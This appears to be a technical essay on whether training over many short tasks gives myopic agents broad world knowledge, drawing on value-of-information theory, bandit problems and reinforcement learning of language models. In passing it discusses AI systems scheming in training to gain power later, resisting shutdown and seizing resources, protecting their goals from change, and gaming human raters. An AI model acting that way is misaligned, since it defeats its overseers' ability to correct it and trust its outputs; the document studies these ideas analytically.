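# Training-time selection pressure and the agent's own goal horizon: whether many short tasks build a broad world model

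## Two ways a system can come to know the world

A machine-learning system can come to know things about the world in two ways. Training can give it knowledge in advance, by adjusting the system over a very large number of tasks. The system can also find something out during a task, because the information would help with what it is trying to do.

Suppose engineers train a language model on several million separate medical questions, each with a short case and a few possible answers. The model picks an answer, a program marks it, the training procedure adjusts the model slightly, and the next question concerns a different patient. After enough rounds, the model can identify which antibiotics are dangerous for someone on blood thinners. It learned this without searching for it, since it had no way to search during a question and no use for the fact afterward.

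The model and a physician treating a breathless patient both end up knowing something, but only the physician has a reason to find it out. Her patient has either pneumonia, which calls for antibiotics, or a clot in the lung, which calls for blood thinners, so she orders a scan. If she intended to prescribe the same drug whatever the scan showed, she would have no medical reason to order it.

The contrast matters for AI systems that pursue only the task in front of them. Such a system has little to gain from curiosity, but it may still know a lot about other things. The exam model also had nothing to gain from curiosity, and it knows a good deal of medicine.

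### Agents, policies and what training does to them

An *agent* is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far and the task $g$. For the exam model, the history is the text of one question and the actions are the possible answers. A thermostat has a policy too, so a policy need not involve a goal in any rich sense. An *episode* is one run of a task, such as one exam question or one game of chess, after which the situation resets.

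In a neural network, the policy is stored in the *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network did. When the network's answers are probabilities, a common loss is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the right diagnosis a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

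*Gradient descent* is the usual way of reducing the loss. The procedure works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, called a *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to increase the reward rather than reduce a loss. In both cases the step repeats over many batches of examples, and engineers then usually release the model with its weights frozen.

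Over many such steps, training tends to keep changes that lower the average loss or raise the average reward. This tendency is *selection pressure*, and it operates whatever goals the agent has, even if it has none. The average is taken over the *task distribution*, which is the full set of tasks used in training and how often each occurs. Selection leaves *amortised knowledge* in the weights, which the system acquires once, during training, and need not work out or seek again in use.

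The other way an agent can come to know the world is by pursuing its own goals. An agent's *goal horizon* is how far into the future those goals extend. An agent is *myopic* if its goal horizon extends no further than the immediate step or the current short episode. An agent has an *in-episode incentive to learn* when gathering information would help it achieve the goal it is pursuing now. The physician has such an incentive when she orders the scan.

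Both routes are visible in the objective that Zhu gives for an agent with many tasks:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

The term $r_g(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward on task $g$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum adds up these rewards over the $T$ steps of a single episode, and the outer average runs over all environments $e$ and tasks $g$. A myopic agent that seeks reward has reason to consider only the sum for its current episode, whereas training improves the policy on the whole expression. A fact that helps on one task in a thousand is therefore useless to a myopic agent working on any of the other 999, but a policy that contains the fact scores better on average, so training can select for it.

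### Which episode?

Whether a training task counts as short depends on what "episode" means. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, distinguishes two meanings. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit the engineers have chosen to call an episode, such as a chess game or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for ignoring consequences. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but no longer, because nothing that happened after training could have affected the weights.

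The two can differ. Carlsmith describes an agent that, in each one-day episode, either takes 1 point of reward for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking the point always yields one more point that day, whether or not the previous day's agent gave (11 against 10 after a gift, 1 against 0 otherwise). Does training still push the agent towards giving, since agents that give would get more reward over many days?

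Whether the agent learns to give depends on the algorithm. Krueger and colleagues ran the experiment in 2020 with simple agents, and Carlsmith reports that plain policy-gradient learning, which strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that follows them within the day, learned to take the point. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that the update favours the action that earns more reward on a given day and gives no credit to whatever caused the day to start well. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time, even in a form that ignores all reward after the current day. An agent that mostly gives also starts most days with a gift, which raises its estimate for giving, so the incentive extends beyond the one-day episode.

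An outer layer of selection can have a similar effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the engineers keep the one that does best in the last game. This creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, though Carlsmith thinks outer loops like this may push much more weakly than gradient descent.

Language models are the most important case here because they train on what looks like the shortest possible task, predicting the next word. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, however, the computation at one word also feeds into the predictions for later words, so training shapes that computation partly by its effect on those predictions. Carlsmith warns that treating a single next-word prediction as the whole episode is misleading.

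The agent's own goal horizon is a separate question. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes may behave just like one that wants as many as possible over all time, in which case both earn the same reward. Carlsmith's analogy is evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for outcomes a trillion years away. Trainers could also instill long-term goals deliberately through immediate feedback. If a supervisor scores each action right away by its likely effect on the company's long-run profit, the model may end up aiming at long-run profit.

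So short episodes do not guarantee short-term goals, and we have to assume that an agent is myopic before asking what a myopic agent would know.

### Two things called a world model

"World model" is also ambiguous, which Zhu calls surprising for such a widely used term. Researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators, models of a system's dynamics, and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. That is too broad for this report, because a system can have some of these and lack others.

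In one sense, a world model is internal information from which one can recover the *current state* of the environment, such as where the pieces stand on the board or what is wrong with the patient. In the other sense, it is information from which one can recover the *results of actions*, such as what position a move would lead to or what a drug would do. Zhu writes this second kind of knowledge as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, the distribution of the next state given the present state, the action and the environment. Either kind can exist without the other, since a radiologist may read a scan perfectly without knowing how the disease responds to treatment, and a pharmacologist may know what the drug does to each disease without being able to tell which one this patient has.

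Prediction alone does not guarantee knowledge of the second kind. Zhu separates passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to what the agent does. If doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, a passive model of hospital records would correctly predict that people on the drug die more often, but a physician who took that as the effect of prescribing it would make a serious mistake.

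A policy is distinct from both kinds of world model but related to them. Zhu points out that one joint distribution over actions and future observations has three relevant conditional distributions: choosing an action given the context, predicting what follows from an action, and inferring which action led to an observed change. Zhu adds that good decisions "often" require a policy to capture relevant aspects of the environment implicitly. How much it must capture, and in which of the two senses, depends on the tasks. For example, answering an exam question about a diagnosis requires knowing the patient's state, while answering one about what would happen if the patient stopped a drug requires predicting the results of an action.

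### Where the question came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought to prominence in AI safety the idea that having a goal gives a system a reason to learn. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. In a companion talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied the same reasoning to learning. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If such a system can learn faster within its domain, he argued, it will have "better performance forever", so nearly any such system has a strong motive to improve itself, and to model itself carefully before it tries.

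The argument depends heavily on the word "forever". A system whose goal expires in ten minutes benefits from better performance for only those ten minutes, minus the time it spent improving.

The best-known version of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists better cognition among these aims, and for similar reasons he expects agents to value many kinds of information. But he adds that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions, that knowledge takes time and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. His example of an organism that prefers less intelligence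 is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He is confident that an agent would place a *very* high value on cognitive enhancement in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

Gallow argues the opposite in *Instrumental Divergence*. If a superintelligent agent's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to improve its own cognition first, because the person would wait longer for the milk. He argues more generally that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but they don't set out to earn it because of the time it would take and the odds of failure. He then models an agent whose desires are drawn at random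 from all possible desires. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, but some bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open for later.

It is unclear how far that result applies to trained systems. Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, and calls it a fair worry that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. The milk example works without the random draw, but only if the goal includes the words "as soon as possible". Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether there really are 32 and whether they meet the specification, and gather more resources for further tests, as long as testing had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Although its goal is small, it would always have some reason to keep checking.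 A deadline or a penalty for taking longer would weaken that reason, but even the milk agent would benefit from checking which shop is open.

The argument so far concerns an agent's own reasons for learning about the world, but a system can also get its knowledge from training. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. In humans the two usually go together, but an expert whom a drug prevented from forming long-term memories could still solve hard problems in his field. In AI the two are routinely separated. Rewards shape a reinforcement learner's behaviour during training but play no part in its performance afterwards, and a released system can be fixed software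 whose knowledge came from the pooled experience of many copies. Drexler also holds that limiting a system to a bounded task does not require limiting what it knows about the world.

Current language models complicate his distinction a little, because a system with frozen weights may still do some learning within an episode. It can adapt to information in its input, which is called *in-context learning*. But Drexler's main point stands, and it reveals a gap in the argument from short goals, since an agent with no reason to learn may still know a lot.

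Training will not necessarily fill the gap either. Omohundro argued that evolution and economic competition can act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines itself can look for weaknesses nobody has yet exploited. Gradient descent has a similar limit, because it corrects only the ignorance that shows up in the loss. It is an open question whether training on very many short tasks still builds a broad world model into an agent whose own goals end too soon to give it much reason to learn about the world.

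## When an agent has a reason to gather information

The physician ordered a scan because the result could change her prescription. Decision theorists measure this kind of reason by the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides than by deciding straight away. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on the subject used the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. A spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay him is the profit it expects if it knows that bid, minus the profit it expects if it has to guess.

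In symbols, the value of making an observation $E$ is

$$V(E) = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e_k]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where the $e_k$ are the possible results, $a$ is an act the agent could choose, and $U(a)$ is how good the outcome of that act would be by the agent's own standards. The last term is what the agent expects from the best act it can choose now. In the first term, the agent picks the best act separately for each result, and the sum weights each of these by how likely the result is.

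The agent's goal horizon enters through $U$, which counts only outcomes within that horizon.

### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that $V(E)$ is never negative, so an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which is short. Let $g(a,k)$ be the probability of result $e_k$ multiplied by the expected utility of act $a$ given that result. Then

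$$\sum_k \max_a g(a,k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k g(a,k)$$

The left side is what the agent expects if it looks first, and the right side is what it expects if it must choose a single act to cover every result. Looking first cannot be worse, because the agent can ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway. As Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge*, the gain is zero only if the agent is already certain of the result or every result would lead it to the same act.

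Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from part of what he knows or from all of it, and each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the figure based on everything he knows. Good answered that it leads to better bets. An earlier proof is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page note that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

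Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. Making the observation must not change the thing observed. In his example, someone lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The agent must also be confident that it will update its beliefs correctly and then act on them. Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities.

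The most important condition here is that the information is free, which it rarely is. If gathering it involves a loss of $c$, the agent should gather it only when $V(E) > c$. The loss may be a fee, a delay, or the payoff the agent gives up by taking a worse option to see what happens. This last kind is the usual loss in *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. An agent typically takes the loss once but can use the result in every later decision, so whether the information is worth gathering depends heavily on how many decisions remain.

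### A machine that may be worth trying

Suppose a machine pays either 1 or nothing each time the agent plays it. Half of all machines are good and pay with probability 0.8. The other half are bad and pay with probability 0.2, and the two kinds look identical. On each turn the agent can play its machine or take a sure payment of 0.6, and it wants the highest total over a fixed number of turns.

On the first turn, the machine pays $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ on average. Trying it therefore costs the agent 0.1 compared with the sure payment. In return, the agent learns something. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine is good after one win is

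$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and the next play is then worth $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which beats the sure payment. After one loss, the probability that the machine is good drops to 0.2 and the next play is worth only 0.32, so the agent should take the 0.6.

With one turn, there is no later decision for the result to improve, and the comparison is simply 0.50 against 0.60. With two turns, an agent that starts with the machine expects 0.5 from the first turn, followed by 0.68 if it won and 0.60 if it lost:

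$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 1.14$$

Two sure payments come to 1.20, so the agent still should not try the machine.

With three turns, an agent that wins the first play has two turns left and should play again. A second win, which has probability 0.68, raises the probability that the machine is good to about 0.94 and the worth of the last play to about 0.765. If the second play loses, the win and the loss cancel out, the probability returns to 0.5, and the agent takes the sure payment. The last two turns are therefore worth $0.68 + 0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.60$, or about 1.392, after a first win. After a first loss they are worth 1.20. The whole plan comes to

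$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.392 + 0.5 \times 1.20 = 1.796$$

which is very slightly less than the 1.80 from three sure payments.

The fourth turn changes the answer. After a first win, the agent plays again. If it wins a second time, it should stay with the machine for both remaining turns, which are worth about 1.529 together, because even a loss on the third turn would leave the machine looking better than the sure payment. If the second play loses, it takes two sure payments. So the three turns after a first win are worth $0.68 + 0.68 \times 1.529 + 0.32 \times 1.20$, about 2.104, and the plan as a whole is worth

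$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 2.104 + 0.5 \times 1.80 = 2.452$$

against 2.40 for always taking the sure payment.

| Turns | Always the sure payment | Best plan that starts with the machine | Cost of the first play | Value of its result in later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.796 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.452 | 0.10 | 0.152 |

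The agent has the same beliefs and reasoning ability in every row. It always loses 0.10 on the first play, and it can recover that loss only when it has four turns.

Now suppose the agent goes through a thousand one-turn episodes, each with a new machine. It takes the sure payment a thousand times and never sees a machine pay out, although half of them were good. (If the machines had markings that gave away their kind, training could teach the agent to read them, even though no single episode would give it a reason to experiment.)

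### Patience and the Gittins index

Many tasks have no fixed number of turns. Researchers usually model them with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ turns from now by $\gamma^t$. We can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another turn, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ an episode lasts ten turns on average.

A problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs is called a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slang name for a slot machine. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, survey its uses in economics, where it is a standard model of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what one already knows. Planning over many machines at once looks very hard, because the agent would have to consider every sequence of plays and results. John Gittins found a much simpler method. The agent gives each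 machine a score that depends on that machine alone, and always plays the one with the highest score. This score, the *Gittins index*, is

$$G = \max_{\tau \ge 1}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]}$$

where $X_t$ is the payment on turn $t$ and $\tau$ is the turn at which the agent gives up on the machine, which can depend on the results so far. The index is the best average payment per discounted turn that the agent can get from a machine it is free to abandon. It is also the sure payment that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and playing. The method works only if the machines are independent, a machine that nobody plays stays as it was, and the agent discounts at a constant rate.

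The example machine's index is 0.50 for an agent that ignores the future, about 0.56 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.70 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.79 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It passes 0.6 when $\gamma$ is about 0.66, which corresponds to an average episode of just under three turns.

The index is the machine's average payment of 0.50 plus a bonus for what the agent might learn. A machine known to pay exactly half the time gets no bonus, however patient the agent is. In *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, Gittins and Wang (1992) proved for two common kinds of payoff that if two options have the same expected immediate reward, the more uncertain one has the larger bonus.

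Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, shows that when payoffs follow a normal distribution and $\gamma$ approaches 1, an option's index approaches the $\gamma$-quantile of the agent's beliefs about the option's average payoff. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is roughly the value that the agent is 99% sure the true average does not exceed. So a very patient agent ranks options by how good they could plausibly be, while a fully myopic one ranks them by their expected payoff on the next turn.

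### Stopping before the truth

Even a patient agent may never find out which option is best. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can learn only by trying prices. The seller discounts future profit and follows the optimal policy. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that such a seller is not, in general, certain to learn the truth about demand eventually.

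In the machine example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ starts by playing, because the machine's index of 0.70 is above the sure payment of 0.6. As soon as its losses outnumber its wins, the index falls to about 0.54 and the agent switches to the sure payment. It learns nothing about the machine from the sure payment, so it never switches back. One good machine in five loses on the first play, and others win at first but fall behind later, so the agent permanently abandons a quarter of all good machines. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it keeps playing until it has three more losses than wins, and abandons only one good machine in 64. That share shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, but it never reaches zero while $\gamma$ is below 1.

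The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that stays with a bad machine keeps getting evidence that it is bad.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a much more general class of problems. In all these cases the agent behaves optimally by its own standards. It stops testing because it expects to lose more from further tests than it would gain from the answer.

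### What a short horizon still allows

An agent with a short horizon can still have a reason to learn, since Good's theorem holds for myopic agents as well as patient ones. The one-turn agent refuses to play the machine because it expects 0.10 less from playing than from the sure payment. If it could watch someone else play the machine once before it chose, it would take the machine after a win and the sure payment after a loss, and expect 0.64 instead of 0.60. It should therefore pay up to 0.04 to watch. If an expert could tell it which kind of machine it faced, that information would be worth 0.10.

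An agent's reason to gather information depends on how many decisions the information can still improve and how much is at stake in them, not on how long the episode lasts in clock time. A coding agent may take several hundred steps in an hour-long task, and a file it reads in the first minute could affect most of them. But the agent has a reason to gather information only if it bears on the current task.

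An agent can also learn without trying to, when the action it prefers anyway happens to be informative. If the sure payment were 0.45, the one-turn agent would play the machine simply because it was the better bet, and would see the result as a by-product. (A trained agent might also explore out of habit, but then the cause would lie in its training rather than in anything it stood to gain.)

Harrison and colleagues studied a pricing policy that learns only by accident. It always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer, and it updates its beliefs after each sale or refusal. Companies commonly use variants of this policy. In one of their examples, the seller knows that the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, but not which. At most prices the two formulas give different probabilities, so each customer's decision provides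 some evidence about which is right. But at a price of exactly 1, both give a probability of one half, and the decision provides no evidence.

Suppose the seller comes to assign probability two-thirds to the second formula. Averaging the two formulas gives a sale probability of $1 - 0.5p$, so the price that maximises expected profit from the next customer is exactly 1. Whatever the customer does, the seller's belief stays the same, and so does its price. It keeps earning 0.50 per customer, when it could earn about 0.54 if the first formula is true or 0.53 if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a myopic seller can also converge on this price from other starting beliefs. Small changes to the policy can prevent this. A seller that always avoids the uninformative price learns which formula is true exponentially fast. For two modified versions of the myopic policy, the total expected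 loss from not knowing the formula stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

Even under the unmodified policy, the seller learns only because it keeps its beliefs from one customer to the next. If each customer were a separate episode and a reset erased those beliefs between episodes, the seller would charge every customer its opening price, and only a change to the policy could improve its pricing.

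## What gradient descent does across many tasks

A seller that forgets everything between customers offers each one the same opening price until something outside the episode changes its policy. In machine learning, the training procedure makes that change.

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the network's loss on task $i$, and let $p_i$ be the share of training episodes that use that task. Training tries to lower the average

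$$L(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

The slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The same holds for the average reward in reinforcement learning. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the gradient for a language model as an average over all its prompts. In practice, training estimates this average from a batch of sampled tasks. Any one batch may be misleading, but the errors tend to cancel over many.

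### Why shared knowledge accumulates

Suppose one weight in the medical exam model strengthens the link between "takes warfarin", a blood thinner, and "bleeds easily". This link matters in questions about antibiotics, painkillers, surgery and head injuries. Say such questions make up 3% of training, and the weight has a slope of −0.2 on each of them and no effect on the rest. Its average slope is then $0.03 \times (-0.2) = -0.006$, so gradient descent raises the weight. A weight that helped as much, but only on one question in 100,000, would have an average slope of −0.000002. A weight that helped on some questions and did equal harm on others would have an average slope of zero and would not change.

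A model might get a question about an antibiotic wrong because it ignores the patient's warfarin. After the episode ends, gradient descent adjusts the weights that contributed to the mistake. The next warfarin question uses the same weights, so the model does slightly better on it, even if the question is about a head injury. Each run therefore benefits from the updates made before it, but not from the update it causes.

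This depends on the tasks sharing weights. If engineers trained a separate network for each medical topic, correcting a mistake about antibiotics would not improve the answers about head injuries.

### Machines with coloured casings

We can illustrate the whole process numerically with the slot machines from the previous section. The good ones (which pay with probability 0.8) now have red casings, and the bad ones (0.2) have blue casings. Each agent gets one turn, and the sure payment is still 0.6.

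The policy has one adjustable number for each colour. It plays a red machine with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_{\text{red}}})$, and it treats blue machines the same way using $\theta_{\text{blue}}$. Its expected reward when it sees a red machine is $0.6 + 0.2q$, and the slope of this with respect to $\theta_{\text{red}}$ is $q(1-q) \times 0.2$. If the policy starts by playing half the time, and half the machines are red, the average push towards playing red is

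$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = +0.025$$

Playing a blue machine pays 0.4 less than the sure payment, so the push for blue is

$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times (-0.4) = -0.05$$

The procedure works without the payout probabilities. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses only the action the agent took and the reward that followed. When the agent plays a red machine and wins, REINFORCE raises $\theta_{\text{red}}$ by 0.5 times the step size. A loss changes nothing because the reward is zero. When the agent takes the sure payment, REINFORCE lowers $\theta_{\text{red}}$ by 0.3 times the step size. Many individual updates therefore push the wrong way, and only their average reflects that red machines are worth playing.

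After enough updates, the policy nearly always plays red machines and nearly always refuses blue ones. It earns $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70$ per episode, compared with 0.60 for always taking the sure payment. (If the network could not tell the colours apart, both pushes would fall on the same number and add up to −0.025, and it would learn to refuse every machine.)

No agent had a reason to explore, because none had a later turn in which to use what exploring revealed. The early policy played half the time only because of its initial weights, and it earned 0.55 per episode, less than it would have earned by always taking the sure payment. The engineers had a reason to accept that loss because they wanted a better policy later.

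### Who did the exploring?

In supervised learning, the training data supply the correct answer whatever the network does, so the network doesn't need to explore. Suppose someone has played thousands of machines and recorded each one's colour and result, and we train a network on these records to predict whether a machine will pay. If the network starts out giving red machines only a 1% chance of paying, log loss pushes its estimate up with an average strength of $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.01)$, or about 0.4. The push is strong because the estimate is far too low.

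In reinforcement learning, only the actions that the policy actually samples can teach it anything about their results. If the policy starts by playing red machines 1% of the time, the push towards playing them is

$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.001$$

which is about 25 times weaker than when it plays half the time. With a step size of 1 and exact gradients, the policy needs about 1,100 updates to get from 1% to 50%, and then only about 130 more to reach 90%. With sampled episodes, a batch of 32 red machines has a 72% chance of containing no plays at all. A policy that never plays gets no push in either direction, however good the red machines are.

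So training can supply knowledge that an agent has no reason to seek, but only if the training data cover the relevant actions and their results. Random behaviour sometimes provides that coverage. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) let an agent act at random through 10,000 runs of a car-racing game. They then trained one network to compress each video frame and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the action. Neither network received any information about the score. A controller with only 867 adjustable numbers then learned to drive using the features the two networks extracted. It averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, above the 900 needed to solve the game. Without the predictive network, it averaged 632 and wobbled around the corners.

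Random driving worked because even a bad driver soon finds out what steering does. Ha and Schmidhuber expected random actions to fail in harder environments, where an agent can reach some places only after learning how to get there. If a door opens only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, and 10,000 runs would probably never show what is behind the door. They proposed alternating between collecting data and improving the model, and rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. The agent would then have a motive to explore because engineers had built it into the reward.

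### How exploration limits what language models learn

Language models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, which is largely supervised prediction of text that people have written. At that stage, the model learns from the results of people's exploration instead of exploring for itself. Engineers then often train the resulting *base model* with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, using a program to mark each answer right or wrong.

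Huang and colleagues point out that with such all-or-nothing marking, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. They measure a model's *coverage* by the average number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal answer. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes the resulting "learning cliff" for GRPO, a popular method that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

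Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this dependence by training models on a deliberately trivial task, producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. The two models also differed in other ways, but Clay and colleagues altered the starting probability directly as well. Models first trained on the quotation learned quickly, while models first trained to avoid it failed completely.

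The failure depended on the all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that was close to the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the model had almost no chance of producing at the start. Partial credit works because the model no longer has to produce the whole answer by chance before it is rewarded, but someone has to know what counts as progress.

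Training can also reduce its own coverage. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to the best answer, which is worth 1, and 60% to a decent answer, which is worth 0.8. Its other answers are worth nothing. An exact policy-gradient update raises the logits of both answers, but it raises the decent answer's logit about 36 times as much because the model produces that answer far more often. With a step size of 1, the average reward rises from 0.49 to about 0.56, while the probability of the best answer falls to about 0.95%.

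Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find an optimal answer. REINFORCE makes that answer exponentially unlikely before it recovers, even though the average reward rises at every step, and training can take exponentially many steps to finish. Penalising the model for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, but in the class of models they analyse, penalising it for moving away from a recent version of itself does, provided that version is repeatedly updated. The theorem concerns a specially built worst case, but *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in practice. Reinforcement learning gradually eliminated unlikely words that had opened useful lines of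 reasoning, and performance then levelled off.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by counting the problems each could solve at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest questions the models had solved. The base model had given at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 questions in one set.

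This finding describes particular training methods rather than a limit on reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256 attempts after a teacher gave guidance on problems near or beyond the edge of the model's ability, though the teacher supplied some of what the model had failed to find. Hints have a similar effect in *Off-Context GRPO*, where a full solution prefix raised the average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.091 to 0.790. Making the model's choices more varied seems to help much less. In *POPE* (2026), bonuses for less predictable words left the share of hard problems with no correct solution in eight attempts close to the share under ordinary training.

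### Does the trained agent want reward?

The trained casing policy plays red machines and refuses blue ones. Its training does not establish that it does this in order to get paid, because a policy that responds only to red casings would earn the same reward in training as one that pursues payment.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people often confuse what training selects for with what the trained agent wants. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whatever those computations were about. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it would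 reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and he expects training will not usually produce one.

Paul Christiano made the main objection in the comments on that essay. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select the first policy over time. Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task completion might coincide in the early examples, so that an agent comes to want task completion and later avoids experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this was less plausible when the two differ slightly almost everywhere. For example, a model that people rate can nearly always do a little better by working out which answer the rater will prefer. Finnveden's point seems strong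 for language models, since few of their graders measure exactly what the engineers want.

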